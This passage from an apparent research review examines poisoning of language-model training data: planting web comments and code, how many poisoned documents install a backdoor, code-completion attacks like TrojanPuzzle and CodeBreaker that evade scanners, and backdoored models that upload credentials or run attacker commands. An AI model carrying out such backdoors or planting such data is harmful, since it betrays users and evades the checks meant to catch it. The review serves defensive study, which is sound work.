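An attacker searching 190,000 pages would have to write only about 6,500 comments, because software can check whether a page has comments before trying to post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. An attacker who wanted to avoid registering would therefore have to search more than 800,000 pages to find 6,500 of these. Graf and colleagues consider searching between 100,000 and a million pages feasible with automated tools.

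They also point out that a 0.13% share of Common Crawl would be larger than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's corpus. But an attacker would have to try to plant text on every page in the archive to reach 0.13%.

The filters score whole pages, so a short comment mostly passes or fails with the page around it. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments didn't survive significantly more often. Attackers therefore gain little from polishing their wording, although the filters also do little to separate planted comments from genuine ones.

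The estimate makes the attack look easier than it is because it leaves out two obstacles. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, a common website system, so they did not measure how many comments real spam filters and moderators would stop. They also drew their pages from an existing crawl, but a real attacker needs the crawler to come back after the comment appears, which may not happen.

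The 0.13% estimate could also be too high or too low for two other reasons. It uses Common Crawl as a stand-in for large developers' private crawlers, which may visit other pages and store them differently. It also uses only one set of filters. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran text from a data-poisoning service through three public filtering pipelines, and 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it survived. Results for comments might vary less, but a developer with different filters shouldn't assume that 0.13% applies to them.

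The 250-document threshold was also measured with a different kind of poison. Each poisoned document in the German experiment contained 300 tokens of payload, several times the length of Graf and colleagues' comments. Graf and colleagues used their comments to teach preferences between companies, with no trigger, and did not test whether 250 of them could plant a backdoor. The figure of 190,000 pages is therefore only a rough guide to the scale of an attack.

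### Advertisements and press releases

Planting text through adverts fails, though buying them looks like an easier way to put text on thousands of pages. A page arrives with an empty slot and a script that fetches the advert after the page opens. Common Crawl stores the page without running its scripts, so the slot stays empty. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text adverts.

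Some crawlers do run scripts, so Graf and colleagues imitated them by loading 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most advert slots then filled, but 76% held the advert in a separate frame, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 6% contained readable text, but none of it was written by an advertiser; it was either stray code or topic links that Google generates when no advert is available. These results cover adverts sold through automated exchanges. A sponsored article that the publisher hosts on its own site could still get through, though buying thousands of those would be much harder.

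DFRLab found that Common Crawl had visited many websites of Glassbridge, a Chinese propaganda operation, but saved the pages without their articles because scripts loaded the articles separately. Paid press releases on the same network were ordinary page text, and at least one seems to have reached a model's training data. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 release from a Chinese state broadcaster, the model continued it almost word for word.

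### Public code repositories

Planted code goes through different filters from planted web pages. Zhang and colleagues tested how much flawed code would pass the filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model. They collected about 1,000 code samples from Poison Fountain, a service that generates subtly wrong text and code for crawlers. Of the code they checked by hand, 66.5% had defects such as broken logic or misuse of a real library. The filters accepted 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

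If that rate held for other planted code, an attacker would need only about 270 files to get 250 past the filters. The web comments had a far lower pass rate, mostly because the filters reject most web pages of any kind. But Zhang and colleagues did not upload anything, so the 93.6% figure leaves out the chance that a dataset's builders collect the attacker's repository at all. They note that a tool already exists to package Poison Fountain's output into repositories and upload them to GitHub.

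### What people have planted so far

Poison Fountain is an open campaign against AI companies that launched in January 2026. Futurism reported at the time that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies, citing an anonymous source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site. Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to the campaign's service, which writes a new flawed document for each request. Other opponents of AI use tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. Tarpits mainly waste the crawler's time, but the nonsense on those pages can also enter training data.

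Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for web addresses where people said they were running such tools, and found eight. They then checked what Common Crawl had stored from each between January and June 2026. Three had worked:

| Source | Copies stored | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a tarpit | 511 | 495 |
| A tarpit on a blogger's own site | 179 | 55 |

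The tools' developers ran all three. The only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight had no record in the archive. One of the other sites blocked AI crawlers, and another loaded its text by script, the same mistake Glassbridge made. The count covers only addresses that people disclosed, and companies don't publish what their private crawlers collect, so the true number is probably higher. Still, 14 documents is not many for a campaign that had attracted national press coverage.

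Zhang and colleagues found one page of Nepenthes text that had passed from the web through Common Crawl into the FineWeb training dataset. It was the only such page in their search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls made in 2025. The two crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and the researchers' copy of FineWeb's filters accepted 3.0% of such pages, so they would expect about one to get through. The page's timestamp in FineWeb matches that of the Common Crawl copy to the second.

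The text from these tools is meant to make models worse in general or to waste resources. It has no trigger and isn't meant to plant a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues observed that hostile text can reach a public archive and, at a low rate, a released training set. They did not train a model on the text, so its effect is unknown.

Propaganda networks operate on a much larger scale. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* summarises a 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The Pravda propaganda network's roughly 150 sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, and chatbots repeated its narratives a third of the time. The Alliance attributes this repetition to training data, but chatbots that search the web could have retrieved the articles when answering.

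DFRLab could not determine whether Pravda articles reached Llama 3.1's training data, because most of them are newer than that data. Tests on older Russian material gave mixed results. Llama continued one article from the state broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times before the model's cutoff. The model reproduced nothing from a second operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of the operation's sites. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models reproduce text most readily when it appears many times in their training data.

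### Whether planted text has changed a deployed model

No one has confirmed that text planted on the web has put a backdoor in a production model. Researchers have observed people planting text, and Llama's recitation of propaganda shows that such material can pass from the web into a model, but neither case involved a trigger.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) makes the closest claim, that text planted on GitHub later changed the behaviour of a DeepSeek model, but this is unconfirmed. The security company Lakera repeats the claim and adds a second case, in which planted text made the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 ignore its restrictions. However, Lakera also says that Qwen's search tool fetched that text. A researcher quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, classed the attack as an indirect prompt injection.

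How soon a chatbot repeats planted text can help show whether it learned the text in training or found it through web search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented article about his skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Training a new model on fresh web pages takes far longer, so the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching. A tester can often check this by turning off web search and asking again.

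A deployed model can also behave as if it had a backdoor when nobody is known to have planted one. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure code for one task, but its code had severe flaws when the prompt added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether it came from planted text, the developer's training choices or an accidental association in the data.

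To confirm a web-planted backdoor, an investigator would have to find the poisoned documents in the training data, show that the trigger produces the payload, and show that it doesn't do so in a comparable model trained without those documents. Most production models' training data is private, so outsiders can't search it for poisoned documents. An attack of this kind could therefore have succeeded without anyone being able to prove it.

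## Estimate how many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to describe the threat from poisoned web text as a poison rate, the share of training data that is poisoned. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data in their 2024 experiments. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so a given rate always meant the same number of poisoned documents, and their results couldn't show whether the rate or the number mattered.

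The distinction matters because larger models train on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla scaling, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. If an attack needs a fixed rate of poisoned documents, the attacker has to write more of them as models grow, so the size of the dataset is a defence. If it needs a fixed count, the attacker's work stays the same, while a larger dataset includes more pages where an attacker could plant poison.

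### The 72 pretrained models

Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each version with three random seeds, which gave 72 models in total.

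The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, suggests that someone could use such a backdoor to make models unusable when they read certain websites. Like a switch to German, gibberish shows up during pretraining, where the researchers measured it by perplexity. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the text's perplexity is

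$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens are very improbable, so gibberish has a perplexity in the hundreds. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger.

The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every model size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, above the threshold of 50. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the size of each model's training data and shows how many such documents an attacker would need to reach a 0.1% poisoning rate.

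| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, 250 documents is about 620 times fewer than the old 0.1% assumption implied.

The timing of when each model learned the backdoor also suggests that the number of poisoned documents is what matters. In Anthropic's charts, models with 500 poisoned documents learned it between about 25% and 55% of the way through training, while most of those with 250 learned it after the halfway point. Both groups had seen somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents by then. The 600M model learned it after a similar number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half the normal amount of clean text, the normal amount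 or double.

However, 250 documents were barely enough for the 600M model. It began to change only about 75% of the way through training, after roughly 190 of them, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with at least 400 for the larger models. Souly and colleagues tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this backdoor lies somewhere in that range and may differ between models.

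### Scattered and concentrated poison

Souly and colleagues tested the German backdoor as a second payload. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point and ran it for 300 steps, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Each step processes a batch of 1,024 text sequences, so the full run included roughly 300 poisoned sequences at the lowest rate and 15,000 at the highest. Models trained on the same number of poisoned sequences had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

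They also took three versions of Pythia from different points in its training and gave each a few batches of only poisoned documents. All three learned the backdoor after four batches, although the latest version had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest.

Four fully poisoned batches contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. Poison seems to be less effective when it is concentrated in a few batches. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned sequences into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A gradient step is the adjustment of the parameters after each batch, so a hundred poisoned documents affect only one adjustment if they are all in the same batch, but a hundred if each is in a different batch.

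Poisoned web documents would normally be scattered through training, because developers shuffle their data. At Pythia's batch size of about 2.1 million tokens, 260 billion tokens would fill some 124,000 batches, and 250 poisoned documents placed at random would nearly all fall in different batches.

Anthropic notes that an attacker who could get one page into the training data could make that page longer. If the hypothesis about gradient steps is right, this would work well only when the developer split the page into pieces and shuffled them into separate batches. Filters like those for Olmo 3 also remove pages that are too long.

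### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern. When they taught it to answer in German, the attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a similar pattern across earlier fine-tuning attacks, where tens of poisoned examples were often enough.

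Clean data did have a slight effect. For Llama, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{Attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

To hold the success rate constant as n grows, an attacker has to keep 0.86^β × ln n constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, so 0.86^β has to fall to 3/5 of its value, which takes about 3.4 more poisoned examples. If the attack needed a fixed proportion of poisoned examples, the attacker would need 100 times as many as before. The formula the researchers fitted to the Pythia results has no term for dataset size. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so extrapolating this one to trillions of tokens would be risky.

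The training settings, none of which a web attacker controls, made a larger difference than the clean data. The learning rate determines how far each gradient step moves the parameters. When the researchers lowered it by a factor of 16 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. When all the poison came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 examples worked but 20 did not. Poison placed there failed altogether when the learning rate shrank steadily during training, as it does in many real training runs.

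### A replication with a higher threshold

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a more harmful payload. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model, to add a tool call that uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181 across 161 runs. They counted the backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time.

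No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poison. Successful runs became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, but success showed no steady trend with the poison rate. This supports using the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is weaker evidence about dilution than the Llama experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

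Near the threshold, four runs with identical data and different random seeds ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses (the error that training tries to reduce) were almost equal. A single failed run therefore doesn't show that a given count is safe.

The ratio of poisoned to clean examples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models produced the payload on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Poisoned web documents are always a tiny minority of pretraining data, so a web attacker wouldn't face this problem.

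### When clean data changes the result

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when the text seems unrelated. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

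Their explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model tends to associate German with the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the better cue. They express this in a simple regression model, which predicts the share L of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

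$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

With their illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 3% on their own and 76% when combined with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Adding more clean examples raises L only up to a limit set by the number of poisoned examples. With 250 poisoned examples, that limit is 1/(1 + 1,500/250), or 14%.

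In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. When general instruction data replaced the clean lists, the model produced no German. The effect weakened again once dilution left batches with fewer than one poisoned example on average. The gibberish backdoor succeeded even though its poison was probably far sparser than that, so this limit doesn't apply to every attack.

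In other cases, clean data makes poisoning less effective. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can reduce the success of its fine-tuning attack if the defender has enough trusted data. Clarke and colleagues also cite an attack on preference training that failed to produce a general backdoor when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. For that attack, a percentage still seems to be the right way to state the risk.

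### Why dilution might not protect a model

One plausible reason the count matters is that clean text almost never contains a rare-string trigger. Another billion clean pages would give the model almost no examples that contradict the rule that gibberish follows the trigger, so the model would be unlikely to unlearn it. If the trigger is an ordinary string, clean pages also contain it, followed by normal text. The number of poisoned documents needed might then depend on how often the string occurs in clean text. Souly and colleagues used only rare triggers, so their results don't show whether it does.

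General damage to a model does depend on the poison rate. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on corrupted text with no particular trigger and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison rate and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. Adding clean data lowers ε and so reduces this damage. For a developer worried about junk text lowering a model's quality, the relevant measure is therefore the rate, rather than the count that matters for backdoors.

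Mathematical work on backdoors finds that dilution helps only a little as a defence. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. It calculates how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it shifts the input, for the attack to work at a poison rate π. If the neuron can't adapt its features to the data, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can, as modern networks can, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4). When the poison rate is cut by a factor of 100, the trigger must therefore be about 3 times stronger for a neuron that can adapt, compared with 10 times stronger for one that can't.

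Between the 600M and 13B models, the poison rate fell by a factor of about 22. The formula for the adaptable neuron implies that the trigger would have had to become about twice as strong to compensate. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for every model size and saw no loss of success, so the theory explains why the rate has little effect but not why it seemed to have none. It is also unclear what "strength" would mean for a phrase in a document.

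The same difficulty limits a more alarming result from Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025). *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves that one poisoned example can be enough to backdoor some simple models, even if the attacker hasn't seen the rest of the data. But in the proof for linear classifiers, the example's numerical size has to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of clean data. An attacker can do this to a list of numbers by multiplying it, but there is no obvious equivalent for a web page.

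### Why 250 is not a universal constant

Hu and colleagues report the clearest case where 250 poisoned documents weren't enough. Their payload was a command that an agent runs on the user's machine. They put 250 poisoned documents into the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using about as many tokens per parameter as Souly and colleagues. After post-training, none of the models ever produced the command. These were single runs, and unlike in the gibberish experiments, the payload was harder and the models were post-trained before the test. The results show that 250 documents aren't always enough, but not which of these differences was responsible.

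The number needed varies widely between experiments:

| Training | Payload | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | Gibberish | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | Answers in German | 50 to 90 |
| Fine-tuning with a length trigger (Wen and colleagues) | A chosen answer | 90 |
| Fine-tuning on number lists (Clarke and colleagues) | Answers in German | About 500 |
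| Fine-tuning an agent (Pallakonda and colleagues) | An extra tool call | None worked below 750, common from about 1,000 |
| Pretraining, then post-training (Hu and colleagues) | A terminal command | 250 failed, 2,500 worked on at most 1.4% of prompts |

The results may also not hold at the scale of real training. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many. In a dataset of that size, 250 of their poisoned documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens. The flat trend up to 13 billion parameters suggests that the gibberish backdoor might still work, but they did not test poison that sparse.

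The difference between needing 250 documents and needing a few thousand could decide whether a web attack is practical. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13% success rate for planted comments. At that rate, searching a million pages would yield about 1,300 poisoned documents, if comments could carry the poison at all. That is about five times the 250 needed for the gibberish backdoor, but only about half of the 2,500 that barely worked for the terminal command.

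## Assess the risk of planted insecure code suggestions

A backdoor that makes a coding assistant suggest a vulnerable line could do more damage than one that produces gibberish. Gibberish is easy to notice, but a program with a vulnerable line still works, so the flaw may reach everyone who uses it. It is less certain how much poisoned data this kind of backdoor needs. Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* reports that Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern in the gibberish experiments would hold for more complex behaviours such as backdooring code.

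### How a model learns one bad line

Cross-site scripting is a common weakness in websites. It occurs when a site puts one user's text into a page without making it harmless, so that any script in the text runs in other visitors' browsers. Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites, has a standard function that fills in a page template and escapes user input, so that browsers display it as plain text. Programmers can also call the underlying template library directly, which doesn't escape input by default. For ordinary input, both methods produce the same page.

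*TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2024) includes this weakness as one of four test cases. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker collects public files that use the safe call, replaces it with the unsafe one and publishes the altered files. The code before the call stays the same, so a model trained on these files learns to predict the unsafe call when the preceding code is about to fill in a template. Its predictions elsewhere barely change. The trigger is an ordinary programming task, so victims supply it themselves whenever they write this kind of function.

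Clean files work against this attack, because they contain similar code followed by the safe call. A model that simply matched the frequencies in its training data would suggest the unsafe call with probability

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean files that contain this context. Aghakhani and colleagues mixed 160 poisoned files into a fine-tuning set of 80,000, a poison rate of 0.2%. The safe call appeared in 1,345 of roughly 240,000 similar files, so the set probably contained about 450 clean examples of it. Within this context, the poison rate was therefore about 160/610, or 26%.

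### Attacks on code completion, 2020 to 2024

The early attacks targeted autocomplete tools, which finish the line or function that a programmer is writing. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained two such tools on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. One was based on GPT-2, a language model with just over 100 million parameters. The other used an older design called Pythia, unrelated to the language model of the same name.

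In one attack, researchers promoted ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext. They inserted a line selecting ECB into 800 files and added 800 files with harmless uses of the same library to keep the tool accurate elsewhere. The GPT-2 tool never ranked ECB first in the test files before the attack and always did afterwards. A similar attack raised an obsolete security protocol from 2.2% of top suggestions to 90.5%. The other tool, Pythia, was harder to poison. ECB never became its top suggestion, and the obsolete protocol did in only 39.5% of cases. Neither tool became less accurate on ordinary code.

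Schuster and colleagues also aimed the attack at particular projects. A project's files often share a distinctive feature, such as an author line or the name of a module they import. Some poisoned files contained that feature and used ECB, while others had the same encryption code without the feature and used a safe mode. In one example, they estimated that 100,000 other repositories would contain only about two files with both the feature and a choice of encryption mode, so clean data would rarely contradict the link between the feature and ECB.

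The GPT-2 tool learned this rule imprecisely. With 6,000 poisoned files per attack, it ranked ECB first in 49.5% of cases in the targeted projects and 22.0% elsewhere. When the researchers retrained a finished model directly on poisoned files, the figures were 73.6% and 0.3%. An attacker who controls training can apparently target a backdoor much more precisely than one who can only plant files.

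A defender can look for this kind of poison with static analysis, which checks code for known bad patterns without running it. Aghakhani and colleagues found that one rule in a public scanner detected every poisoned file from the simple attack on web templates. They then tried two ways to hide the poison. The first was to put the poisoned code in comments and other documentation text, which scanners usually ignore.

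The second, TrojanPuzzle, also left out part of the unsafe call. Each poisoned file had a random word in the gap and the same word earlier in the file, so the model learned to copy the earlier word into the call. The attack works only if a victim's code has the missing part of the call in that earlier place. The model then copies it and completes a payload that never appeared whole in its training data. In the web template example, 98% of relevant files contained the right word, but for a weakness in database queries only 37% did.

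The table shows results for the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open code model. The results are averages over the four weaknesses and three passes through the data.

| Where the payload appears in the poison | Pass@10, 80,000 files | Pass@50, 80,000 files | Pass@10, 160,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the code | 42% | 57% | 36% |
| In comments | 41% | 55% | 35% |
| In comments, with part missing | 20% | 39% | 20% |

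The poison didn't cause all of these suggestions, since the model already wrote the same flaws at least once in ten tries on about 4% of prompts before fine-tuning. Aghakhani and colleagues also reported each attack's results from the best of three sampling settings, which favours the attacker.

Doubling the dataset while keeping the same poison lowered the attack's success only slightly. For a weakness in code that sends files to users, tripling the dataset made almost no difference, but few clean files used the safe function. By the same estimate as for web templates, the number of clean examples rose from about 30 to about 90, still fewer than the 160 poisoned files. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when clean examples of the context far outnumber the poison.

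Hiding the payload in comments fails if the developer removes comments before training, and a scanner can still detect the flaw when the model writes it into a program. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack designed to avoid both problems. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code, while keeping it functional, until scanners no longer flag it. In a stronger version, the rewriting continues until GPT-4 no longer flags it either. A model trained on the rewritten code then suggests the disguised version.

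Yan and colleagues also used 160 poisoned files among 80,000 and the same small model. They tried three triggers for the web template weakness and sampled 400 suggestions with each trigger and 400 without it. The ranges in the table cover three versions of the disguise and three passes through the data.

| Trigger | Insecure suggestions with the trigger | Insecure suggestions without it |
|---|---|---|
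| A particular comment | 95 to 185 | 0 to 2 |
| An unrelated import line | 122 to 197 | 9 to 80 |
| The usual Flask import line | 107 to 175 | 7 to 32 |

The comment was the most precise trigger, but few victims would type it. Programmers write the Flask import line in their own work, so the attacker wouldn't have to insert it. But up to 8% of suggestions were insecure even without the line, which makes the backdoor easier to discover.

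Yan and colleagues then asked ten programmers, six of whom had security experience, to complete a task with the poisoned model. Nine accepted at least one of two insecure snippets, and the tenth edited the code but left the flaw in place. They accepted code from a clean model about as often, so the disguised flaws don't seem to have made them more suspicious, though ten people are too few to measure a small difference.

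Other language models also missed most of the 30 disguised flaws. Llama-3 detected one and Gemini Advanced detected five. These models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones would detect. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 33 of 40 harmless snippets that used similar programming techniques, so a strict AI reviewer of that generation would have rejected a lot of good code.

Neither TrojanPuzzle nor CodeBreaker poisoned pretraining data. Schuster and colleagues came closer, because their GPT-2 tool learned to code from the poisoned collection itself, but 2,800 repositories is a tiny amount of code by current standards. A corpus 1,000 times the size of the 80,000-file set would contain about 450,000 clean examples of the web template function, and the 160 poisoned files would make up less than 0.04% of all the examples.

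If success depends on the share of poisoned examples in a given context, the attack would probably fail at that scale. An attacker who targeted a rarely used library or a single company's code would face far fewer clean examples. Planted web text therefore seems more likely to affect unusual code than a function that millions of programmers use.

### Twenty poisoned samples

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a different task, in which a model reads a function and writes a short description of it. The trigger was an extra line that doesn't affect what the function does, and the payload was a fixed, false description. Such a backdoor could lead a reviewer who relies on automatic summaries to approve malicious code.

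They chose 20 poisoned samples because half of the repositories in their dataset contribute at least 20 functions, so one poisoned repository could supply them all. They report that 20 samples among 454,451 successfully planted a backdoor. That is true only in a weak sense, since the best attack worked on 14.1% of triggered inputs and most of the others hardly worked at all. Success had been much higher with 300,000 samples:

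| Trigger line | Model | 20 in 300,000 | 20 in 454,451 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | CodeT5 | 82.9% | 2.2% |
| Always the same | CodeT5+ | 61.1% | 2.9% |
| Varied by fixed rules | CodeT5 | 51.8% | 14.1% |
| Varied by fixed rules | CodeT5+ | 10.3% | 0.2% |
| Written by a language model | CodeT5 | under 2% | 0% |
| Written by a language model | CodeT5+ | 49.4% | 0.02% |

A third model, PLBART, never learned the backdoor from 20 samples in any dataset of 100,000 or more.

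Increasing the clean data by about half almost eliminated most of these backdoors, but a hundredfold increase made little difference in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. Twenty samples may be close to the minimum for this task, where small changes in the data or the random seed can decide the outcome. Success was erratic. With the rule-based trigger, CodeT5 scored about 10% at 250,000 samples but 51.8% at 300,000.

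Wang and colleagues also found that small batches help the attacker. With ten poisoned samples among 10,000, average success fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32. Each poisoned sample has its own gradient step in a batch of one, but shares the step with clean samples in a larger batch.

Part of this effect probably comes from less training overall. The researchers kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so a model with a batch size of 32 took about one thirty-second as many steps as one with a batch size of 1. PLBART's quality score on ordinary summaries fell from 18.3 to 2.7, which suggests that it had learned little overall. The other two models lost much less quality, so weaker training doesn't explain the whole effect. Large batches don't guarantee safety, because Pythia learned the German backdoor with batches of 1,024 sequences.

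Text-generation settings mattered only when the backdoor was weak. With five poisoned samples among 10,000, making the model's choice of words more random nearly halved the success rate of two of CodeT5's triggers. Success rates stayed above 94% at every setting when there were 50 or more poisoned samples.

The researchers also tested a common defence called spectral signatures, which represents each training sample as a list of numbers, finds the direction in which the samples vary most, and removes those that lie furthest along it. It detected none of the 8 poisoned samples in a set of 10,000, and none of the 20 in a set of 300,000. The researchers set it to remove only 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned, or 30 samples in the larger set. Earlier studies reported that over 90% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, but poison made up 1% of their data.

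### Tampering with a finished model

Several experiments in 2026 planted code backdoors by retraining finished models. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the trigger is the programmer's coding style. When the prompt used that style, the poisoned models wrote code with an input-checking flaw 95% of the time, and their scores on two standard coding tests fell by less than 5%. The attacker in this scenario fine-tunes an open model and offers it for download as a helpful coding assistant.

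In a demonstration for the security company AISLE, Mada retrained five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to insert malicious payloads into specific codebases, such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that this was simple and reliable, whatever the model's architecture.

Katie Paxton-Fear ran a similar experiment that attracted wide press coverage in July 2026. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), she lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, which makes code scanners. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that she backdoored an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. According to the news aggregator ThreatCluster, she used ten training examples, and the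 backdoor allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

Ten examples can't be compared directly with the far larger counts in the pretraining experiments. Someone who retrains a model can leave out clean data, repeat the poison as often as necessary and choose the learning rate, while an outsider who publishes a web page controls none of this. The retraining experiments are a reason to be careful about who last modified a downloaded model, but they provide little evidence about planted web text. The consequences are more serious when an assistant can run code as well as write it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets and models that make coding agents run code for an attacker.

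### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a financial institution in Tibet comes from a larger test that CrowdStrike published in November 2025. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike gave it 50 coding tasks and varied a short description of the customer in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the prompt, with five answers per task for each version, and used another language model to judge whether the code was vulnerable.

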